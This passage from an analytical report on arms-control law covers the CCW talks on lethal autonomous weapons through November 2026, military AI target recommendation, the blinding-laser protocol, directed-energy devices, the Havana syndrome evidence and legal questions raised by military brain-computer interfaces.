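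Such a model also cannot determine purpose, on which Article I depends. An unexpected strain may come from contamination, a change of product or a weapons programme, and the fingerprint could look the same in each case. False alarms are also a large problem because weapons work is rare. Suppose a system watched 10,000 laboratories, five of which were hiding weapons work. If it caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 105 alarms, and only one in 21 would be correct. People would have to visit the laboratories, question the staff and read the records to identify the correct ones.

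## Autonomous weapons

Of the three treaties, only the CCW could regulate a drone that carries an ordinary explosive charge and chooses its own targets. Its members have been discussing such weapons since 2014 and still have no binding rule about them.

### A drone in Libya's civil war

In 2020, forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that circles over an area, dives at its target and explodes. A panel of UN experts reported in 2021 that weapons of this kind had pursued the retreating convoys of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel called them lethal autonomous weapon systems and said they were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

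The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anybody. The head of STM, which makes the drone, later said that it cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. Both accounts could be true, because an operator could press the button either to approve a strike on a vehicle visible on a screen or to send the drone to look for vehicles, and the wreckage would look the same in both cases.

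Later wars have left similar doubts, because public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks, according to Anews. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators in Ukraine increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, although manufacturers expect people to keep making the decision to strike. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armies have used drones that can strike independently, but only in a few places so far.

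### The law that already applies

None of the CCW's five protocols names autonomous weapons, but a protocol may still apply to the munition. Regardless of who or what selects the target, Protocol III would restrict using a Kargu-2 drone near civilians if it carried an incendiary charge, and Protocol V would cover clearing one left unexploded after the war.

Only the general laws of war govern the choice of target. Suppose soldiers release a Kargu-2 in an autonomous mode over a road where a defeated army is retreating and families are fleeing the fighting.

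The rule of distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians. The laws of war also protect fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software may recognise a truck reliably, but that does not establish whether the truck is carrying ammunition or a family's furniture. Recognising that a man beside the truck is trying to surrender is harder still.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The drone's software might be able to count the people near a truck, but the value of destroying the truck depends on the commander's plans. The commander therefore has to judge proportionality before the launch, for every target the drone might find.

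The principle of precaution requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify a target, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Soldiers cannot call off a drone attack if they have no data link to the drone.

These rules do not make the Kargu-2 unlawful in itself. Its users could probably comply over a stretch of desert where only a military column is moving, by limiting the search area and flight time, but they would find it very hard to comply over a town. The general law applies to each attack separately and sets no minimum for what a commander must know about a target before releasing the weapon. Governments that want a treaty mostly want it to set that minimum.

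### The talks up to 2023

CCW members decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, writes that these meetings became a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

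At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. The conference instead gave the experts ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider "possible measures". A US proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

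In November 2023, the members gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) repeats. The group could therefore write down what a treaty might contain without committing to a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted what he called the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on. Over three years, the group spent thirty days in formal meetings on it.

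### A definition based on capability

Governments had argued for years about what an autonomous weapon is. According to Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, some wanted to reserve the term for machines with human-level cognition, which would have excluded every existing weapon.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, gives a more practical description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, as one or more weapons joined to other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". The definition does not mention AI, so a weapon with simple sensors and fixed rules could qualify. A weapon still counts if its operator sets the parameters of the target or uses it only to destroy objects.

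The adopted version kept the idea of capability. Before the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. The test is what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function.

A test based on capability is almost the reverse of the approach in the CWC, where a chemical's status depends on what its holder intends to use it for. For autonomous weapons, the capability test has a practical advantage. If the Kargu-2 can find and attack targets on its own, it is an autonomous weapon even if its users always fly it by hand, so nobody has to prove which mode it was in over Libya. The disadvantage is that a software update could turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous weapon, and an outsider could not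 see the difference.

The chair also explained that a particular enemy formation counts as a "specific group of targets" if the people planning an attack have themselves identified it. A weapon limited to attacking that formation appears to fall outside the definition. If the planners set the weapon to attack any tank in a valley, the weapon selects which tanks to hit, so it falls inside the definition. Most arguments about real weapons will probably concern cases between these two, such as a drone sent after a formation that has since scattered among civilian traffic.

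### Human judgement and control

The December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of an autonomous weapon comply with international law. It does not specify how much control is needed. A ship's crew might let a defensive gun fire at incoming missiles without approving each shot, because there is no time to do so and civilians are unlikely to be nearby on the open sea. Letting a weapon fire that way over a market would be reckless.

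The draft gives states several ways to ensure this control. They should limit which types of target a weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. A person should assess the legal obligations, in particular how the weapon's selection of targets will affect people. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by learning from new data during the flight, without a person's involvement. Its users should be able to deactivate it in time or rely on it to disable itself. For the drone over the Libyan road, these measures would give an officer specific questions to answer before launch instead of a vague duty of care.

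The United States objected to the term "human control" and, at the March 2026 session, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this was too weak (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The two phrases could lead to different results. An officer can act carefully and in good faith when launching a weapon that nobody can then stop, but it is much harder to say that the officer controls it.

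In September, the US, Turkish and Dutch delegates described the agreed wording as "control and human judgment". That word order avoids the phrase the United States disliked. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise control and judgment directly or indirectly. Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon.

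### The elements adopted in September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September 2026. It was already Saturday, but the chair had stopped the clock while delegates finished the text.

The report has two tiers, prohibitions on some weapons and rules for the rest. The December draft prohibited weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also prohibited attacking civilians with autonomous weapons, and using any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the adopted report restricts systems that cannot comply with the laws of war.

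The other rules apply to autonomous weapons that an army could use lawfully. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that these rules require control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, and arrangements for responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting. It must also be possible to understand how the weapons work in use and what effects they are likely to have.

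The changes of the last two days weakened the report. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. On 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph on this. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked diluting duties that states already had, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it.

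American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly fifteen hours of the final day revising the document behind closed doors, The Washington Post reported. They removed requirements for weapons to be predictable and reliable and for states to consider ethics, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays the Post's story. Human Rights Watch says the final version also no longer mentions explainability, traceability, design or development, and refers only to the laws of war instead of all international law.

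Deleting "predictable and reliable" removed a requirement that engineers could have tested. A weapon that behaves unpredictably may still be unlawful, because an army that cannot anticipate the weapon's effects cannot limit them. Without the references to design and development, the text mostly addresses armies that are about to use a weapon, rather than the companies and ministries that decided what it could do. The narrower legal scope leaves out human rights law, although that law still binds states.

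All this would change little for the drone over the Libyan road, because the elements repeat duties its users already have and add only some detail on how to meet them. The report is also not binding. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 and has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has. It read the paragraph on weapon reviews the same way.

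Even so, Russia, the United States, China, India and the treaty's supporters have agreed on one description of an autonomous weapon, after failing to do so for a decade. Under the report's proposal, the Seventh Review Conference would endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch reports that 70 of them were parties to the CCW. That is more than half of the convention's 128 parties, which is enough under Article 8 to call a conference on a new protocol. Panama suggested exploring this option, though the consensus rule could still block a protocol at the conference.

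Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. RBC-Ukraine reports that they wanted it finished within a year. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose the proposal.

The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. Under the mandate, the experts must "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's. Anews says the instrument would cover how the laws of war are applied and implemented in relation to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

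The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says it was replaced with "develop", probably a translation of the same verb. The new verb does not rule out a binding treaty. In 2019, the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was binding. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the CCW's experts do not know what kind of text they are writing. They must also decide by consensus, so any member can prevent a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

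Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks from the first day, while the US delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept. The same account says that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. France may be more flexible, since its delegate had said in September that the new mandate could be for negotiations. China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. But Human Rights Watch noted in its 2021 list of countries supporting new law that China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons.

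### The arguments over a treaty

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons with AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. The treaty's supporters agree that the laws apply in full, but reply that general rules have never stopped states from making specific ones. Austria told an earlier session that developing the law is states' job, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers supports Austria's position. The laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but CCW members adopted the ban because that general principle had not settled whether armies could use these lasers.

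Russia also says that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. This may be true of some of them, since a weapon that recognises tanks accurately might hit fewer other things than an artillery barrage would. But this argument only supports allowing weapons that reduce harm, which most proposed treaties would allow, and not weapons that cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

Russia accepts the principle of human control but wants each state to decide how to apply it. Austria objects that states would then apply and interpret the principle in many different ways, which could undermine the law. Russia took a similar position on the gas used in the Moscow theatre, and that position has the same weakness here, because each government would set its own limit.

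The United States bases its position more on the difficulty of the work. At the September preparatory meeting, it asked for more time to consider how existing rules apply and when a state should review a modified weapon. It also wanted a mandate of several years, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States later proposed taking five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can agree on a treaty in fifteen months.

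The open questions are real, and France, which was willing to negotiate, named several of the same ones, including how to test the weapons and how to make accountability work in practice. But governments can and often do settle such questions during treaty negotiations. The US case for more technical detail is also less convincing because its diplomats had just spent a day removing some of the detail that the group had.

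India worries that a new framework could stigmatise emerging technologies and impede legitimate research. A treaty based on the September elements would be unlikely to do that, because the elements no longer mention development.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that goes well beyond existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the same words the CCW's protocol on mines uses to describe an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of killing people unlawfully, including wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that if these weapons are developed, police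 forces might use them, and armed groups or criminals might acquire or misuse them.

A government could argue that some uses are safe, such as guarding an isolated base in an area that civilians cannot enter. This argument has some merit, but it holds only if the weapon stays where the army put it. Armies made much the same argument about minefields, and civilians have continued to step on the mines.

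The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because the status of other objects can change. An army may use a civilian bus to carry troops in the morning, and the bus may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. Israel's Harpy, which its manufacturer calls fully autonomous, could meet this condition because it is built to attack radars. The Kargu-2 could meet it only if its software limited attacks to recognisable military equipment.

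This restriction would put armies at some disadvantage, because an enemy who moves ammunition in ordinary vans would be safe from autonomous attack. A person could still order a strike on a van after checking what was in it. The September elements include neither of the ICRC's proposals. An earlier draft contained a restriction to military objects, but the chair had already removed it in the July version.

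### AI that recommends targets

Every version of the definition describes a weapon that acts without human intervention. If AI proposes a target and a person approves it, the weapon is not autonomous, and the rules under discussion do not apply. The same is true if a person selects the target through a brain-computer interface.

Armies already use AI in this way on a large scale. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3. The Washington Post reported that the US military used a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

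That is one target every minute and a half. The speed alone does not show that the checks were careless, because a hundred people working in parallel around the clock could have spent more than two hours on each target. An investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, whether they saw the underlying evidence or only the software's conclusion, and how often they rejected one.

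Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies may come to substitute a program's probability estimate for a legal assessment. The law still applies to whoever approves the strike, and the rule of precaution requires that person to do what is feasible to verify the target. The law does not specify whether reading a program's recommendation counts as verification. The CCW's experts had a related provision, which required people to check certain AI-identified military targets before an attack, but American and Russian diplomats deleted it on the last day of the talks, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*.

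Companies have tried to set their own limits. Anthropic's terms prohibit using its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Varella writes that early in 2026 the US Department of War pressed the company to change its terms and designated it a "supply chain risk" when it refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The military continued to use Claude in the war with Iran, including to help identify targets, which the company's restriction on autonomous weapons did not prevent.

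OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the designation. Under the reported wording, its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore depends on rules made elsewhere. No treaty requires human control in those words, and the United States has opposed including them in one. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force, but President Trump ordered it revised in June 2026, and the new version had not appeared by late September.

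### Other places to make rules

The UN General Assembly can discuss issues that the CCW leaves out, and it decides by vote. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. A year later, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a second one, which led to consultations in New York in May 2025. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* reports that the consultations were open to all UN members and covered human rights, ethics and security as well as the laws of war. Delegates could therefore discuss policing and border control, which normally fall outside the CCW.

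In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on CCW members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, went further and backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Three weeks later in Geneva, many of the same governments had to accept a mandate that left out the word "negotiations".

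The Assembly's wider talks on military AI in June 2026 included systems that recommend targets. International summits on responsible military AI also cover these systems, but support for the summits' non-binding texts has fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the text from the 2024 Seoul summit, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed the one produced there, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

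Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly could start such a negotiation by majority vote. Russia has said that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. In September, South Africa, which wants a treaty, also advised against the move because splitting the talks could deepen the divisions between states.

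A treaty made this way would probably be agreed sooner and contain more substantial rules, but Russia and the United States would be unlikely to join. Neither has joined the mine ban, though that treaty led many other armies to give up mines. Mines were cheap, old and of limited value to the states that renounced them. Governments that now expect autonomous drones to determine the outcome of their next war may be less willing to give them up while their rivals keep theirs.

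## Energy devices and brain-computer interfaces

CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had begun to use them widely, but in November 2026 they could not agree even to "negotiate" on autonomous weapons. A blinding laser destroys the retina, the light-sensitive part of the nervous system at the back of the eye. Other devices might harm the ears or the brain with sound or radio waves. Brain-computer interfaces raise different legal questions, because an army would mostly connect them to its own soldiers rather than aim them at the enemy. Few of these devices use a chemical or a germ, so the broad bans in the CWC and the BTWC do little to control them.

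### How states came to ban blinding lasers

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who attended the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few governments with an interest in the weapons objected, and most others thought laser weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the subject twice at the UN General Assembly and met the same indifference.

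Articles in military journals persuaded the ICRC that blinding laser weapons were real. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of laser specialists, doctors, psychologists and lawyers. Governments that opposed a new rule argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other war injuries. At the last meeting, which 37 government officials attended, participants disagreed about whether the ban on unnecessary suffering already made blinding illegal, but most wanted a specific rule.

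The CCW's first review conference was meant to strengthen the rules on landmines, but Sweden pressed hard to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a new protocol, and only the United States had openly opposed it.

That spring, the Chinese company Norinco marketed a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on the US laser programmes, most of them unknown to the public and much of Congress. Fifty-one members of Congress then wrote to the defence secretary supporting a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and backed the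 negotiations.

The United States lost little by the decision. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser two months after the Army ordered the first 20 units. A spokesman said that the weapon was of little value and that a soldier carrying its backpack could have carried nothing else. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that the United States and 43 other countries approved the protocol in October. It entered into force in July 1998.

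In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the ICRC slightly overstated the case when it called the ban on blinding laser weapons the first ban on a weapon before its battlefield use since states outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. Ratnasabapathy (1995) reported in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* that Britain had put lasers on warships in the early 1980s, and that the ICRC itself had said a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded a US soldier in 1991. But no army had yet issued the weapons to large numbers of troops.

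### What the protocol bans and what it allows

Article 1 of Protocol IV prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and bars members from transferring them to anyone. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The delegates added this point to the text at the ICRC's urging, because they disagreed about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second use.

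Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, which can blind people by accident. Article 2 requires members to take all feasible precautions against this, including training their troops. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including against optical equipment.

The exemption for optical equipment is the hardest to interpret. A laser aimed at a camera may incidentally blind somebody nearby, but a laser aimed at binoculars does nothing to the binoculars and blinds the person looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that this cannot be incidental, so Article 3 does not excuse it. Her reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words. However, Article 1 protects only the naked eye and eyes with glasses or contact lenses, so a government could reply that a weapon designed to blind only people using binoculars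 is outside the ban.

Dazzlers are lasers that temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, and the protocol allows them because the blindness is not permanent. But Doswald-Beck notes that a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. When the protocol took effect, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that the United States appeared to be converting some of its former blinding weapons into dazzlers. The protocol would still prohibit such a weapon if permanent blinding remained one of its intended functions, but an outsider would have trouble proving that intent.

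The protocol also does not ban production. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that such a ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. A member may therefore build and store blinding lasers as long as it does not use or transfer them. Drollette (2014) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that research on other laser weapons continued.

The ICRC had proposed a much broader rule, that "blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Several governments said they could ban blinding with lasers but were uncomfortable banning blinding weapons without specifying the type. The ICRC's wording would also have covered devices that blinded people with other forms of energy, but the protocol as adopted covers only lasers and only permanent loss of sight. It does not cover a laser that burns the skin or a sound weapon that destroys hearing.

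### Heat, sound and radio waves

Directed-energy devices send a beam of energy at a target. The US military's Active Denial System heats people's skin with millimetre waves to make them move away. The military sent it to Afghanistan in 2010 but brought it back unused. Police forces and ships' crews use loudspeakers that can project painfully loud sound over long distances.

No CCW protocol restricts either device, and the CWC does not apply because neither uses a chemical. An army therefore may not use tear gas as a method of warfare to drive soldiers out of a trench, but no treaty forbids it to use a heat beam for the same purpose.

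The general laws of war still apply, including the ban on unnecessary suffering and the duty to review new weapons. A review of the heat beam would have to cover its effects on people who cannot move away, since a beam that briefly hurts someone who can run may seriously burn someone who is trapped or unconscious.

In peacetime, national law and human rights law govern police use of these devices. Even the ban on blinding lasers does not apply to policing outside an armed conflict. Austria proposed that the ban apply in all circumstances, and seven states preferred that, but the negotiators limited it to wars between states and civil wars.

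### The evidence on Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats in Havana began reporting headaches, vertigo and other symptoms consistent with head trauma. Canadian diplomats there soon reported similar problems. By 2023, the US government had counted at least 1,500 possible cases worldwide, according to Meduza. Many patients believe that a foreign government, probably Russia, attacked them with a directed-energy weapon, but Russia denies this.

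Two groups of American experts thought such a weapon was at least possible. In 2020, the US National Academies found that pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible explanation for the symptoms. In 2022, a panel for the intelligence agencies concluded that this energy could plausibly explain some cases, and that ultrasound could do so only at close range.

The intelligence agencies nevertheless judged in 2023 that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible. They repeated this judgment in January 2025, though no longer unanimously. Officials said other causes explained the vast majority of cases. Global News' *‘Havana syndrome’ report doubting foreign role was flawed* says a 2024 Canadian government report reached a similar conclusion and pointed to existing medical conditions, environmental factors and ordinary illnesses. Business Standard's *The mystery of the 'Havana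 Syndrome'* (2026) says an internal FBI report had suggested "social contagion", in which anxiety spreads symptoms through a group.

The US government has since abandoned its official position without adopting another. In June 2026, the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (Lillis, 2026) reports that, according to her office, the assessments had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. These faults, if real, are serious reasons to distrust the agencies' conclusion, but they do not establish that anyone attacked the patients.

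The evidence that such a weapon could work has become stronger. In 2024, a Norwegian government scientist who doubted the theory built a device that emitted pulsed microwaves and tested it on himself. The Washington Post's sources said he developed neurological symptoms. As a sceptic, he was less likely than a believer to have imagined them. But the test involved only one person, who knew when the device was on, the sources were anonymous, and the symptoms did not exactly match the classic cases, according to Digi24's *Un om de știință norvegian sceptic a testat asupra sa arma*. The US government also secretly paid more than $10 million for a device that produces pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts, and the Pentagon tested it for more than a year.

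Evidence that anyone has used such a device is weaker. The Insider, an investigative outlet that worked with *60 Minutes* and *Der Spiegel*, attributes the incidents to a Russian military intelligence unit. In March 2026 it described a CIA officer in Central Asia whose family felt a powerful vibration at home in 2020. Blood tests on the officer, his wife and their child found proteins that can indicate brain injury. Anxiety does not easily explain this finding, but the tests cannot identify what caused any injury. In 2024 the US National Institutes of Health published brain scans of a larger group of patients, which showed no significant differences from those of healthy volunteers.

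In July 2026, *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a government task force on Havana syndrome was using a firm that tracks mobile phones, which could help show who was near the patients at the time. In October, the journalist Catherine Herridge reported at least six new suspected cases at a military hospital near Washington. The hospital had not yet responded, according to Blick's *Mysteriöses Havanna-Syndrom*. On the public evidence, such a weapon is possible, but nobody has shown that one caused any particular case.

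If Russian agents did use a radio-wave weapon on diplomats, they probably broke several rules of international law, including the duty to respect a diplomat's person. But they did not break any of the three weapons treaties, because radio waves are neither a chemical nor a biological agent and no CCW protocol covers them. Such an attack would also be harder to investigate than the Navalny poisoning, because radio waves leave no residue for a laboratory to identify.

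This uncertainty also makes a new protocol unlikely. By 1995, supporters of a laser ban could point to a Chinese sales leaflet, a US Army contract and doctors' explanations of exactly how the beam destroyed the retina. Supporters of a ban on radio-wave weapons would first have to persuade other governments that the weapons exist.

### How an interface works and what armies have tested

A brain-computer interface records the brain's electrical activity with sensors on the scalp or electrodes in or on the brain. Software called a decoder, which usually relies on machine learning, looks for patterns associated with particular intentions and turns them into commands, such as moving a drone upwards. Implants pick up clearer signals than headsets but generally require surgery. Some interfaces also stimulate the brain, for example to give the user of an artificial hand a sense of its grip.

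Active interfaces let the user control something deliberately, while passive ones only monitor the user's state, such as tiredness or stress. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, the summary of a conference in Geneva, describes active headsets as still slow, noisy, inaccurate and unable to decode complex thoughts.

Accounts differ on how far military use of brain-computer interfaces has gone. Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, writes on an ICRC blog that the United States and China are field-testing them. In its summary, UNIDIR describes military work as mostly laboratory research with limited testing, and expects the first practical uses in medicine, recruitment and training. The published results fit UNIDIR's description better.

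In 2012, the US military's research agency, DARPA, reported results from a system that searched video for possible threats and showed them to a soldier wearing a cap of electrodes. The software then checked the soldier's brain signals for the automatic response to something important. Adding the soldier cut false alarms from 810 an hour to five, and the combined system recognised 91% of the targets.

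DARPA said in 2015 that a paralysed woman with a brain implant had flown a simulated fighter jet, and in 2018 that a volunteer had directed three simulated aircraft at once. In 2023, Australian researchers working with the country's army reported that a soldier had steered a four-legged robot with a headset. The user looked at one of several flickering squares, and a decoder identified which one from activity in the visual part of the brain. It could distinguish nine commands in about two seconds, with up to 94% accuracy.

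Choosing a square this way is more like pressing a button with one's eyes than like mind reading. At 94% accuracy, about one command in 17 is wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for commands that walk a robot across a field, but not for commands to fire a weapon.

### Whether an interface is a weapon

Whether a brain-computer interface is a weapon depends on what it is connected to. A headset that alerts a commander when a pilot is exhausted is not a weapon, because it plays no direct part in an attack. A headset that steers an armed drone is part of a weapon system, like the joystick it replaces. A device designed to stimulate an enemy's brain to cause pain or confusion would itself be a weapon. Gielas cites researchers who think such a device is possible in principle, and warns that it could also be used for torture.

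The duty to review new weapons avoids much of this problem, because Article 36 also covers any new "means or method of warfare". According to UNIDIR's summary, the duty includes equipment that plays a role in carrying out attacks, so a state would have to review the drone headset even if nobody called it a weapon. A useful review would examine the headset and the drone together, because even if the drone were accurate and the headset safe to wear, using them in a crowded street would be unlawful if the decoder often confused two commands.

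An implant complicates this because it puts part of the equipment inside a person. Gielas worries that armies may come to treat soldiers with implants as components of weapons. The law gives them no basis for this, since a soldier with an implant is still a combatant and has the same protection when wounded or captured as any other combatant.

That protection may be difficult to apply. A captured soldier with a working implant might still be able to call in a strike without moving or speaking, and the captors might not even know the implant was there. Captors who feared this might treat every soldier with an implant as a permanent threat. Speakers at UNIDIR's conference suggested that users should be able to switch the device off and that a reliable third party should verify this. Armies would probably resist letting outsiders examine classified implants, but without such a check their own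 soldiers would be in more danger when they surrendered.

### Control and responsibility when software reads the brain

A brain-computer interface could strengthen human control by letting one person direct a swarm of drones that would otherwise have to act on their own, but it could also weaken control because a decoder has to interpret the person's intention before it reaches the drones.

Suppose a soldier wearing a headset that decodes her brain signals is watching a street through a drone's camera. If she deliberately selects a vehicle and the drone attacks it, a person chose the target. If she selects one vehicle and the decoder registers another, she did intervene, but the software in effect chose the target. The hardest case is if the drone fires because the decoder has detected her automatic reaction to a man carrying a long, thin object, which may have been a fishing rod. Her brain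 supplied the signal, but she did not decide to fire.

A government could argue that any signal from the soldier's brain counts as human intervention, which would keep the drone outside the CCW experts' description of autonomous weapons. That reading would defeat the purpose of requiring human judgement, since an automatic reaction involves no judgement about whether the man is a combatant. The experts have not settled whether such a signal counts. The obvious remedy is to require a separate, deliberate confirmation before the weapon fires, but this would give up some of the speed that makes interfaces attractive to armies.

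Decoding also makes it harder to hold someone responsible. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and Gielas points out that an apparently accidental killing might result from the soldier's intention, a malfunction or a flaw in the decoder. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) write in the UNIDIR primer *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* that if the interface also sends information to the brain, soldiers may be unable to tell the machine's suggestions from their own thoughts. An enemy might also hack the device and insert false signals.

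These problems affect individuals more than states, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of a soldier's state of mind. Commanders may also find it harder to escape blame, because an officer who can see on a screen that a soldier is exhausted cannot easily claim afterwards that the soldier's mistake was unforeseeable.

Gielas suggests that recordings of brain activity could help investigators judge whether an action was deliberate. They might show that a soldier was under extreme stress, but interpreting them would also require a decoder, so a court would be using one uncertain reading of the brain to check another. Soldiers would also lose much of their privacy. A log of the signals the interface's decoder received, the command it produced and its confidence level would be less intrusive and probably more useful.

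### Whether the BTWC and the CWC cover devices

Mantellassi and Madziwa accept that some neurotechnologies could serve as weapons without being biological or chemical weapons in the usual sense. But they argue that the BTWC and the CWC are broad enough to cover any capability that uses "toxicity to affect life processes", or that has "no justification for peaceful, protective or prophylactic purposes". On this view, such a device might still be illegal under either treaty.

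The treaty texts support this only for devices that contain or deliver a substance or a living thing. The reference to toxicity comes from the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical, and a radio wave is not a chemical, even if it harms the brain. The reference to peaceful purposes comes from Article I of the BTWC, where it applies to biological agents and toxins. If it applied to capabilities in general, the BTWC would ban most bombs and rifles.

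Electrical stimulation would be hard to classify as a chemical weapon, even though it makes nerve cells release chemicals that carry signals to other cells. The victim's own body makes those chemicals, and it would be a great stretch to say that a person with a radio transmitter had produced them or used them as a weapon. The same reasoning would make a loud noise a chemical weapon, because nerve cells also release chemicals in response to sound.

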